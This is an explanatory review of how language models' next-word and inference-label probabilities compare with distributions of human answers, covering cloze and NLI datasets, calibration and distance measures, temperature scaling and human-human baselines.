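# Miscalibration of language models to human judgements, and training on several human labels per input

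## Model probabilities and human answers

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. People also vary in how they continue a text. Forty people asked for the next word usually give a dozen or more different answers. The share of people who give each answer is the human distribution, and the probabilities the model assigns to the same answers are the model distribution. The model is miscalibrated to human judgements where the two differ. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, and computer scientists have both measured this gap. Some have tried to narrow it by training models on many people's answers to each input instead of a single answer.

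The Provo Corpus, a collection of short English passages with people's guesses at each next word, includes the opening "There are now rumblings that". *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) prints 35 of the answers. Six people wrote "are" (about 17%), four wrote "can", and three each wrote "sound" and "shake". Four other words appeared twice each and eleven appeared once, making 19 different answers. Part of the disagreement is grammatical. Some people took "that" to introduce what the rumblings are about and wrote "the" or "someone", while others took it to begin a description of the rumblings themselves.

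A second sentence allows a direct comparison of people and models. Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, asked people to finish "He hated bees and feared encountering a". Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, list several models' top completions for the same words, including those of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia-2.8B, from an open family of research models.

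| Rank | People (share of answers) | GPT-2 | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hive (43%) | bee | swarm |
| 2 | swarm (19%) | swarm | bee |
| 3 | bee (9%) | hive | h |
| 4 | nest (8%) | black | was |
| 5 | wasp (6%) | bad | colony |

The lists overlap, but the order differs. GPT-2's "black" and "bad" would both need a noun after them. People knew from the blank that they were supplying the last word of the sentence, but a model that receives only the opening does not get this information. Pythia's "h" and "was" look odd for another reason, related to the units that models work in.

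### From tokens to words

Language models work with tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them and LLaMA, a later model from Meta, about 32,000, according to Lopes Rego, Snell and Meeter (2024), in *Language models outperform cloze predictability in a cognitive model of reading*. Given a context $c$, the network computes a score $s_t$ for every token $t$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

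$$q(t \mid c) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. A model therefore gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however tiny. Pythia's "h" is probably the start of "hive" or "hornet", and its "was" is probably the start of "wasp".

People answer in words, so a comparison needs word probabilities. The usual method multiplies along the fragments. For a word made of tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$,

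$$q(w \mid c) = q(t_1 \mid c) \times q(t_2 \mid c, t_1) \times \cdots \times q(t_n \mid c, t_1, \ldots, t_{n-1}).$$

If "carpet" splits into "car" and "pet", multiplying the token probabilities can never make "carpet" more probable than "car", because the probability of "car" is the first factor in the product. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, correct for this by including the probability that a space follows, which marks the end of the word. Suppose a model gives "car" a probability of 0.10 and, after "car", gives "pet" 0.60 and a space 0.30. With the correction, "car" gets 0.03 and "carpet" gets close to 0.06, so "carpet" is now more probable.

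In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) instead have the model generate a few tokens, cut the text off after the first complete word, repeat this many times and count the words. The counts combine the different token sequences that can spell the same word. Sampling takes computing time, so they drew 1,000 samples per context from GPT-2 but only 40 from larger models.

Jacobs and colleagues use only the first token of each human answer, which lumps "hive" and "hornet" together when the first token of both is "h". They judge the distortion generally negligible because they found that most answers are single tokens. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) also uses the first token, on the same sentences, but reports that only about 50% of answers are single tokens.

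The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters over a very large body of text to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with suitable responses, and it turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions in a conversation.

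GPT-2 takes the opening of a passage and gives a next-word distribution directly. For an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, Groot and colleagues had to write a request, "Return one plausible next word for the following context." They therefore measured the distribution of replies to that request, which could change with different wording.

### The cloze task

The human answers come from the cloze task, which Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. He removed words from a passage and asked readers to put them back. Psycholinguists now mostly use a version closer to what GPT-2 computes, in which participants read only the beginning of a text and supply the word they think comes next (Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy, 2020, *Cloze Distillation*). The cloze probability of a word is the share of participants who supply it. In the sentence about bees, 43% of participants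 supplied "hive", so its cloze probability is 0.43.

Pooling the answers in this way assumes that all participants draw their answers at random from the same distribution. Researchers rarely state this assumption, though Jacobs and colleagues do. It could fail in an example from Lopes Rego and colleagues, where one reader may find "house" more likely than "place" after "I met him at my" and another may not. Each person normally gives only one answer, so the pooled data can't show how uncertain each person was. If 43% of the answers are "hive", everybody may lean somewhat towards "hive", or 43% of people may be sure of it while the rest never think of it.

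The number of participants limits how small a share the human distribution can show. With 40 answers, the smallest share above zero is 2.5%, and a word that 1% of the population would give has about a two in three chance of not appearing. Model probabilities have no such minimum, so some of the difference between a model distribution and a human one comes from the limited number of human answers.

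### Three datasets

*The Provo Corpus* (Luke and Christianson, 2017) contains 55 passages of about 50 words each from online news, popular science magazines and old fiction. It uses the answers of 470 people from Brigham Young University, whose average age was 21. Each person read five passages, which appeared one word at a time, and typed the word they thought would come next. This gave about 2,690 prefixes (a prefix is a passage up to some point) with about 40 answers each, though some have as few as 19. Eisape and colleagues count an average of 15 different answers per prefix. A separate group of 84 people read the same passages while a camera tracked their eyes, so Provo also has a reading time for each word that a reader looked at.

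Provo's text is ordinary published prose, and people often fail to guess the next word. One passage begins "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still", and the next word is "blocked". Only 7% of participants wrote "blocked", though 79% correctly gave a verb. The two most common answers were "closed" and "covered". Provo is smaller than its number of prefixes suggests, because prefixes from the same passage share most of their words. Groot and colleagues kept each passage whole when they split the corpus into training and test data, to prevent leakage between the two.

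The Peelle norms consist of 3,085 sentences of eight to ten words, each with the last word missing and at least 100 usable answers. The researchers wrote the sentences and aimed for a mix of easy and hard endings. An easy one is "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", which 94% completed with "sour". The 303 participants were American native speakers with an average age of 40, and some completed every sentence.

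Peelle and colleagues asked for "the first word that comes to mind, not the most interesting response", whereas the Provo participants were asked to predict a text. A first association and a considered prediction can be different words, so the two datasets may not measure quite the same thing. Researchers still collect norms of this kind. *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* (Sterner, Stadler and Knolle, 2026) provides a set for 619 German sentences.

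ChaosNLI deals with judgements about sentences instead of missing words. Its main task is natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether a statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral), given a context. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 votes on each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets.

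Two of these are SNLI and MNLI. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper that uses ChaosNLI, the writers for SNLI saw the caption of a photograph and wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MNLI extends the scheme to a wider range of speech and writing. In the third source, αNLI, each item gives two observations and two hypotheses, and the task is to choose the hypothesis that better explains how the first observation led to the second.

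Nie and colleagues chose 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items on which exactly three of five earlier labels agreed. The other 1,532 items in ChaosNLI are the whole αNLI development set, unfiltered. Two thirds of ChaosNLI was therefore selected for disagreement, so its average level of disagreement is a poor guide to NLI in general. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new votes on each of 100 SNLI items where all five earlier annotators had agreed. The average entropy of the votes, a measure of spread that is zero when everyone agrees, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI.

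Careless clicking could also produce disagreement, so the researchers tested their workers with items that have a nearly unanimous answer. About 40% of the workers who tried to qualify for the SNLI and MNLI items failed the entry test. The researchers also included test items during the work and stopped anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%.

The majority label sometimes changes when more people vote. In one item, a woman wearing headphones sits on a bench, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral.

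### Two senses of calibration

"Calibration" usually means calibration to accuracy, in which, for example, 80% of the answers that a model gives with probability 0.8 are correct. This is a property of a set of answers, and it requires a correct answer for each input. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) defines a second sense, calibration to human uncertainty. It requires that, on each individual input, the model's probability for each answer equals the share of people who would give that answer.

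An αNLI item shows how a model can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. In the item, Sadie was on a huge hike, and luckily she pushed herself and managed to reach the peak. In the new votes, 58 people thought it more likely that she had almost given up midway, and 42 that she had wanted to go to the top. A model that copies the human distribution gives these answers probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42, so it is perfectly calibrated in the second sense. Accuracy is usually measured by treating the majority's choice as the correct answer. The model prefers the same answer as the majority, so on 100 items like this one it is right 100 times, with a confidence of only 58%. By the standard of accuracy it is badly underconfident, and to meet that standard it would need a confidence of 100% on items that divide people.

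Baan and colleagues conclude that calibration should not be measured against a majority vote where people really disagree. The problem is specific to the majority vote. If the same model were scored against the answer of one randomly chosen person per item, it would be right about 58% of the time and would count as calibrated.

A model can also be calibrated to accuracy without matching human judgements. For example, annotators might all label three items entailment and a fourth contradiction. A model that gives entailment a probability of 0.75 on all four items is right on three of them, so it is perfectly calibrated to accuracy, but it doesn't match the human distribution on any of them.

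### One continuation per context

Ilia and Aziz suggest that a model trained on billions of words of human writing may still fail to reproduce human variety because most contexts are unique. The opening about closed schools and buried cars probably occurs in a single article, where the next word is "blocked". Training on that article raises the probability of "blocked" after those words and lowers the probability of every other word. The article contains no evidence that other people would have written "closed" or "covered". This conjecture motivated Groot and colleagues' experiments. If the missing range of answers is the problem, then training on many answers per context should help.

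This is only a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. A network uses the same parameters for every context, so what it learns from one sentence about streets carries over to others. Training on one continuation for each of many similar openings can therefore teach it a spread of possible continuations. The conjecture holds only if this pooling falls short, which the uniqueness of contexts does not establish by itself.

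Eisape and colleagues point to a rival explanation in 2011 work by Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy, who found that people's guesses differ systematically from the frequencies of words in text. A participant who types "closed" is trying to predict the next word, while the journalist who wrote "blocked" had no need to be predictable. A model could therefore predict writers' words very well and still fail to match people's guesses. Training on the guesses should narrow the gap under either explanation, so an improvement would not by itself show which one is right.

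## How the gap between model and human distributions is measured

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), and it deals with calibration to accuracy. It uses only the model's most probable answer to each input and the probability of that answer, which is the model's confidence. Researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, with more weight on bins that hold more predictions:

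$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) calculates the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads, using five bins. Three predictions have a confidence above 0.8, with an average of 0.87, but only two of them are right, so the gap in that bin is 0.20. The gaps in the two lower bins are 0.045 and 0.063, and the weighted average of the three gaps, the ECE, is 0.10. With ten bins, the same predictions give an ECE of about 0.18. The number of bins matters less with large test sets, but it is still an arbitrary choice. ECE also uses only the probability of the top answer, so a model that gives three labels 0.70, 0.30 and 0 gets the same ECE as one that gives them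 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15.

### A perfect copy of the votes

When the majority's label counts as correct, a model that reproduces the human vote shares looks underconfident, as the example of Sadie's hike showed. Baan and colleagues measured how underconfident it looks. Its top answer is always the majority's answer, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin, but its confidence is below 1 wherever anyone dissents. Its ECE is therefore 1 minus the majority's average share of the votes.

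On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the perfect copy had an ECE of 0.25, which means the majority label had 75% of the votes on average. The researchers also tested RoBERTa, a 2019 network they fine-tuned on SNLI. Its ECE was 0.14, better than the perfect copy's, although it chose the majority label on only 74% of the items.

### Distances between two distributions

The alternative to ECE is to compare the two distributions item by item. Suppose that 100 people judge an NLI item, and 60 vote entailment, 30 neutral and 10 contradiction. A model gives the same three labels 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Write $p$ for the human shares and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

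$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 + 0.23 + 0.07) = 0.30$$

TVD is also the largest difference in probability between the two distributions for any set of answers. Here that set is entailment alone, which has probability 0.60 in one distribution and 0.90 in the other.

The KL divergence depends on ratios instead of differences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c} = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.07} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.03} \approx 0.31$$

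The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Most of the total comes from the neutral label, where the model's probability is less than a quarter of the human share. KL divergence is not symmetric, and exchanging $p$ and $q$ gives 0.23. In the original direction, the divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody gave. With $p$ and $q$ exchanged, it is infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer that nobody in the sample gave, which is almost always the case in next-word prediction.

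The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by taking the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, then averaging the results. In the example it is 0.06 nats. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) uses that distance and TVD to compare people's votes on entailment from text with their votes on entailment from images.

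Baan and colleagues propose TVD as their main measure and add two coarser ones. The entropy error is the entropy of the model distribution minus that of the human distribution, where entropy is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. In the example, the votes have an entropy of 0.90 and the model's probabilities 0.39, so the error is −0.51. A negative error means that the model's probabilities are less evenly spread over the labels than the votes. The ranking score is the share of items on which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the voters, as it does in the example.

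Pavlovic points out that each of the coarser measures misses some errors. Entropy stays the same when labels swap probabilities, so a model that gave contradiction 0.60 and entailment 0.10 would have an entropy error of zero. The ranking score depends only on order, so probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 in the right order would score as well as an exact match.

TVD, too, can miss errors in how a model ranks the labels. If the model swapped its two small probabilities and gave neutral 0.03 and contradiction 0.07, it would wrongly rank contradiction above neutral. The KL divergence would rise from 0.31 to 0.48, but the TVD would still be 0.30. TVD also treats all labels as equally different from each other, which is a drawback on a rating scale, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), who ran a competition on predicting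 human disagreement, give this as a reason to score ratings with the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far probability has to move along the scale. Next words have no such scale, so a model is penalized as much for predicting "covered" where people wrote "buried" as for predicting "Tuesday".

There is no agreed standard for measuring the gap, which *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) gives as its reason for reporting several measures side by side. According to earlier work cited in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), the choice of measure can change which model ranks best.

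### What temperature scaling does to the distances

Temperature scaling is a common remedy for a poor ECE. It divides all of a model's scores by one constant, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Baan and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa and compared the results on all the measures. The table reports the average absolute entropy error.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature 2.0 | Perfect copy of the votes |
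|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean TVD to the votes | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Mean entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

ECE fell by almost four fifths, while the distance to the human votes fell by about a sixth. This can happen because temperature scaling uses the same constant to flatten the predictions on every item, whether or not people disagree about it. For example, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which turns the model's 90/7/3 into 68.4/19.1/12.5. With human votes of 60/30/10, the TVD drops from 0.30 to 0.11, but if all 100 people had voted entailment, it would have risen from 0.10 to 0.32.

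RoBERTa's errors followed this pattern. After scaling, fewer items had a very large TVD, but fewer also had a TVD near zero. The average signed entropy error rose from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain on average. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test data, so the ECE of 0.03 is the lowest that temperature scaling could reach on that data. A somewhat lower temperature might have given a better TVD.

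### Scoring against single votes

Baan and colleagues say that one advantage of TVD is that it is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a penalty. $S(P,Q)$ is the average penalty of forecast $P$ when the outcomes follow the distribution $Q$. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) defines a rule as proper if $S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, and as strictly proper if every forecast other than $Q$ has a higher average penalty than $Q$. Under a proper rule, a forecaster cannot lower the expected penalty by reporting a distribution other than $Q$.

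TVD fails this test when each outcome is a single vote. If one person votes for label $y$, the distance between the forecast and that vote is $1 - q_y$. The average over many voters is $1 - \sum_c p_c q_c$, which is lowest when the forecast puts all its probability on the most popular label. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual vote, and the Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the forecast and the vote. The table gives the average penalties when the true shares are 60/30/10.

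| Forecast | TVD to one vote | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 (the true shares) | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 90/7/3 | 0.44 | 1.21 | 0.69 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.80 |

The true shares score worst of the three forecasts on TVD, and full confidence in the majority scores best. In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) prove that absolute error always has this defect when there are two outcomes. They also give a general method for turning an improper scoring rule into a proper one, which turns absolute error into the ordinary error rate.

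The log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The average log loss equals the entropy of the votes plus the KL divergence from the votes to the forecast. For the forecast 90/7/3, this is 0.90 + 0.31 = 1.21. The forecaster cannot change the entropy, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero. The Brier score similarly splits into a fixed part, here 0.54, and the squared distance between the votes and the forecast, here 0.15. As Ferrer and Ramos (2024) note in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, the main practical difference is that the log loss becomes infinite if the forecast gives zero probability to any label that received votes, while the Brier score has an upper limit.

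The remark about TVD is therefore true only in the weaker sense that, if the human distribution is known, TVD is zero for an exact match and positive for everything else. With 100 votes per item, as in ChaosNLI, the vote shares are close enough to the true distribution for this to work. With five votes, it can fail. If an item's true shares are 60/30/10, with contradiction at 10%, five voters will give contradiction no votes 59% of the time. The forecast with the lowest average TVD to the shares of five votes is 60/40/0, which scores slightly better than the true shares.

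Several current benchmarks have about that many votes. Leonardelli and colleagues moved from log loss to the Manhattan distance, which is twice the TVD, because an earlier study had found that log loss behaves in counterintuitive ways. One of their datasets contains possibly ironic replies with about five annotators each, so its Manhattan scores favour somewhat overconfident predictions. Squared distance to the vote shares does not have this problem, because the true shares minimise it on average however few people vote. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports both the Manhattan distance and a squared distance of this kind, the soft Brier score.

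Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures such as ECE should have no role in comparing models. A model that ignores its input can be perfectly calibrated to accuracy, as the earlier example with a constant 0.75 showed, but a proper scoring rule gives it a poor score. Their argument is sound, and single votes are enough to rank models with proper scores. But with single votes, we can't tell how much of a log loss of 1.21 comes from human disagreement and how much from the model's error. Measuring how far a model is from the human distribution therefore takes several votes per item.

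### Recalibration when the correct label is in dispute

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw one vote at random from each item's human distribution, compute ECE against these votes instead of the usual labels, and average the result over 100 rounds of draws. A model whose predictions match the human distribution exactly therefore has a "true-label" ECE close to zero.

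They show with artificial data how recalibration on majority labels can go wrong. The data form three clusters. The label is certain in the two outer clusters, while in the middle one people would choose one label 70% of the time and another 30%. The majority label in the middle cluster is always the same, so the log loss against majority labels keeps falling as the model's confidence there approaches 1. Temperature scaling gave a temperature of 0.62, which sharpens the predictions. Ordinary ECE improved from 3.25% to 1.11%, but true-label ECE worsened from 6.26% to 9.64%.

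The failure is milder on ChaosNLI. Tao and colleagues fit the temperature on half of the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items and tested on the other half. The table shows their results for RoBERTa-Large, with log loss computed against the vote shares.

| | True-label ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 27.79% | 1.384 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 10.55% | 0.886 |
| Temperature fitted to vote shares | 3.22% | 0.862 |
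| Temperature fitted to one random vote per item | 2.82% | 0.862 |

The raw model was so overconfident that even fitting to the majority labels raised the temperature, though not enough. For DeBERTa-v3, a second classifier, fitting to the majority labels gave a temperature of 3.81, and fitting to the vote shares gave 5.28.

One random vote per item was enough because the log loss is strictly proper, the votes average out over some 1,500 items, and there is only one constant to estimate. Tao and colleagues also tried a more flexible method with twelve parameters. It did worse than temperature scaling (11.55%) when fitted to majority labels, but reached 2.57% when fitted to vote shares, so the choice of labels mattered more than the flexibility of the method. A set of photographs with about 51 human votes each gave similar results. The study's two medical datasets are weaker evidence because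 their disagreeing doctors are simulated.

Any drop in the log loss column equals the drop in average KL divergence between the votes and the model, because the entropy of the votes is the same in every row. Fitting the temperature to majority labels reduced that divergence by 0.50 nats. Switching to vote shares reduced it by only another 0.02 nats, although true-label ECE fell by more than two thirds. ECE averages over all the items in a bin, so it can be low when the model is too confident on some items and not confident enough on others. Temperature scaling cannot separate the items people dispute from the ones they agree on, which training on many votes is supposed to teach a model to do.

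### Sampling noise and the human-human baseline

Even a perfect model would not get a TVD of zero in most studies, because the human distribution is an estimate from a limited number of people. Suppose that ten words are equally likely to come to mind, and that two groups of 20 people each supply one word per person. Each word should get two answers in each group, but by chance one group may give it four and the other none. The TVD between the groups is about 0.37 on average, even though both draw from the same distribution. For two groups of $n$ people it is roughly

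$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TVD}] \approx \sum_c \sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{\pi n}}$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. Groups must be four times as large to halve the noise. With 100 people in each group, the average in the example falls to 0.17. The noise also grows with the number of plausible answers. Two groups of 20 that choose between only two equally likely words differ by about 0.13. Next-word data, with a dozen or more answers per context, is therefore much noisier than NLI data with three labels.

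Researchers often split the people into two groups and report the distance between the groups' distributions as a human-human baseline. If the split is random, this distance is entirely sampling noise, so it depends on the size of the groups. A baseline from groups of 20 is therefore not comparable to the distance between a model and 40 people.

Even when the group sizes match, the human-human baseline can mislead. Both human groups have sampling noise, but a model's probabilities have none if they are computed exactly. In the example with ten words, a perfect model would have an average TVD of 0.26 to a group of 20, compared with 0.37 between two such groups. A model that only equals the human-human baseline can therefore still improve, and one that beats it isn't necessarily better than humans in any meaningful sense.

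*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) gives a human-human baseline for labels on political texts. With fine-grained categories, the TVD was 0.45 between two groups of annotators, 0.49 between a combination of several models and the annotators, and 0.57 to 0.59 for single models. The combination looks almost as close to people as people are to each other. With broader categories, the TVD between the annotator groups drops to 0.19, while the TVD between the combination and the annotators drops only to 0.32. Much of the apparent closeness with fine-grained categories may therefore come from the noise that many small categories add.

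Baan and colleagues built their baseline by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item, treating the share for each label as a classifier's output, and comparing these shares with those from all 100 votes. Because the 20 votes are part of the 100, this slightly understates the human classifier's error. On an item with shares of 60/30/10, its expected TVD is about 0.10, compared with about 0.12 for 20 new people. RoBERTa's averages of 0.26 and 0.22 are about twice as large, so noise does not explain them. Two such human classifiers also had nearly identical distributions of error across items, while RoBERTa, with or without scaling, made large errors that the human classifiers almost never made.

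Small samples also distort entropy, making people look more unanimous than they are. A single vote always has an entropy of zero. Five votes from a population with shares of 60/30/10 have an average entropy of 0.67 instead of the true 0.90, so a model that matched the population exactly would seem too uncertain. Statistical corrections exist, but they give different results. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates how well any model could predict people's emotion labels, and finds that the estimate depends substantially on which correction is used.

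### Who the votes come from

Like Jacobs and colleagues with the cloze data, Baan and colleagues assume that all annotators share one distribution, and they admit that this is a simplification. For a single item, the assumption is milder than it sounds. If every vote comes from a different, randomly chosen person, the votes are draws from the population's average distribution even if each person's own distribution is different, so the noise calculations above still hold.

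The distribution of human judgements is hard to estimate when the same few people label every item. In one of the datasets that Leonardelli and colleagues used, the same four annotators rated how closely the questions in each of 500 pairs paraphrase each other, on a scale from −5 to 5. They gave the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" ratings of −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average, 1.25, is not close to any of the four ratings, and four other people might have split quite differently. Having the same annotators rate another 500 pairs would not show how other people would answer.

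For this reason, the competition's second task was to predict each annotator's judgement. Two teams predicted the annotators one by one and then combined the results into a distribution. Another team found that information about annotators, especially their nationality and ethnicity, improved its predictions. This suggests that some of the disagreement is systematic, although the team warned against relying on such features.

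*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) also drops the assumption of a shared distribution. It treats each annotator as a separate source of labels and measures the TVD between every pair of annotators, averaged over items. With four annotators and 500 items, its error bound puts the estimate of the largest distance within about 0.07 of the true value, with 95% probability. The distance is hard to interpret when each person gives only one label per item, because it is then the share of items on which two people disagree. Two people who both drew their labels from the same 60/30/10 distribution would disagree 54% of the time, even though their views were the same. To separate this random disagreement from real differences in view, researchers would need repeated answers from the same person, or each person's own estimate of how likely each label is.

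## Comparisons of next-word predictions with human completions

Jacobs and McCarthy (2020) made an early comparison on the Provo Corpus in *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction*. The predictions of the three neural models they tested generally corresponded closely to people's, but the models gave too little probability to the words people guessed. This shortfall was especially clear for content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. Later studies have measured it in more detail, but most tested small or old models, which limits what they can show about current ones.

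### Three models on the Provo Corpus

Ilia and Aziz compared the whole distribution of model predictions with that of human completions for each context. They tested the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), BLOOM-176B (an open model from 2022) and ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version). They gave GPT-2 all 2,687 Provo contexts, but gave BLOOM a random 669 and ChatGPT 500 because of the cost and limited access.

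The researchers sampled complete words from each model by the method described earlier and discarded samples that did not contain one. At most 0.2% of a model's samples were discarded, usually because the model had ended the text instead of continuing it. ChatGPT needed instructions, so they first asked it 40 separate times for a plausible next word. Because the replies hardly varied, they also asked it once for a list of 40 plausible words. The human-human baseline compares two groups of about 20 people per context.

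| | Mean TVD to people | ECE (author's word is correct) | ECE (people's most common word is correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human answers pooled | – | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Second group of people | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2, trained further on Provo passages | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| ChatGPT, 40 separate requests | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
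| ChatGPT, one list of 40 words | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Every model's predictions are further from people's completions than a second group of people's completions are. A perfect model would score below the human-human baseline, so GPT-2's real shortfall is larger than the 0.22 gap between its score and that baseline. BLOOM, a much larger model, is probably somewhat better than its score of 0.61 suggests, because its distributions are estimated from only 40 samples per context, which adds noise to the score.

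In the table, the pooled human answers have an ECE of 0.60 when their own most common word counts as correct, which means that this word has about 40% of the answers on average. A program that always gave the most common word with complete certainty would therefore have a mean TVD of about 0.60. GPT-2 and BLOOM do no better than that, even though they spread their probability over many words as people do. ChatGPT's replies to separate requests do much worse, with a mean TVD of 0.76. If ChatGPT had given the same word every time, this would mean that only 24% of people, on average, chose that word. ChatGPT's TVD is therefore high both because it repeats itself and because the word it repeats is often not the one people choose most.

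The list format could not have scored well, because it gives each of forty different words a probability of 2.5%, however popular the word is with people. Even a list containing all of the 15 or so human answers to an average Provo context would share 15 × 2.5%, or about 38%, of its probability with the human distribution, for a TVD of about 0.62. The actual TVD of 0.82 corresponds to a list containing roughly seven of the 15 answers. Much of the gap therefore comes from the format of the request.

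ECE ranks the systems quite differently. With the author's word as the correct answer, GPT-2 has an ECE of 0.02 and the pooled human answers have 0.14, so GPT-2 seems better calibrated than people. GPT-2's training rewards accurate confidence about what authors write next, and the participants had no such training. But ECE doesn't measure how closely a system's predictions match people's answers. ChatGPT's list, for example, has the worst TVD in the table but one of the lowest ECEs, because each word on it has a confidence of about 2.5% and is seldom right.

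### Domain, temperature and the size of the gap

GPT-2 might do badly on Provo because the passages differ from the web pages it learned from. To test this, Ilia and Aziz trained it further on the original text of some passages, but the TVD on other passages did not fall. They divided 40 passages into four groups of ten and trained on three groups at a time, adjusting only the last two layers because they had so little text.

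This is a weak test because the thirty 50-word passages total only about 1,500 words. It also considers only the kind of text, but the Provo participants, who came from a single university, may guess differently from the people whose writing GPT-2 learned from, regardless of the passage.

A temperature of 0.5, which sharpens every distribution, improved GPT-2's TVD slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when the author's word was counted as correct, but fell from 0.20 to 0.13 when people's favourite word was. The small gain in TVD suggests that GPT-2's distributions were somewhat too spread out on average. As with the NLI classifier in the previous section, a single temperature for all contexts could correct only a small part of the error.

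To help interpret the TVD values, the researchers replaced a random share of GPT-2's distributions with distributions from a group of people, and increased this share until the spread of TVD values resembled the human one. They had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions. The result was similar for groups of 10 and 20 people.

The test compared histograms, and "similar" is an imprecise standard. The mean TVD falls in proportion to the share of distributions replaced, so on the reported averages it would still be about 0.51 at 60%, well above the human 0.42. The test shows that more than half of GPT-2's distributions would have to change before the whole set looked even roughly human, but not that the other 40% were as good as human ones.

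### Context, part of speech and meaning

Ilia and Aziz report that GPT-2 matches people much better in contexts where a verb calls for a particular kind of word than in contexts that leave the next word open. For example, one of the contexts they print ends with "and had been drawn", after which a preposition is likely.

They tested this impression with a regression that predicts the TVD between GPT-2 and a group of people from features of the context, and that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful features towards zero. The largest coefficient (0.117) was for the TVD between two groups of people, which is high where people disagree. The entropy of GPT-2's own distribution came next (0.095), followed by the entropy of the human answers (0.053). The length of the context had a coefficient of zero, so GPT-2's predictions did not get closer to people's with longer contexts.

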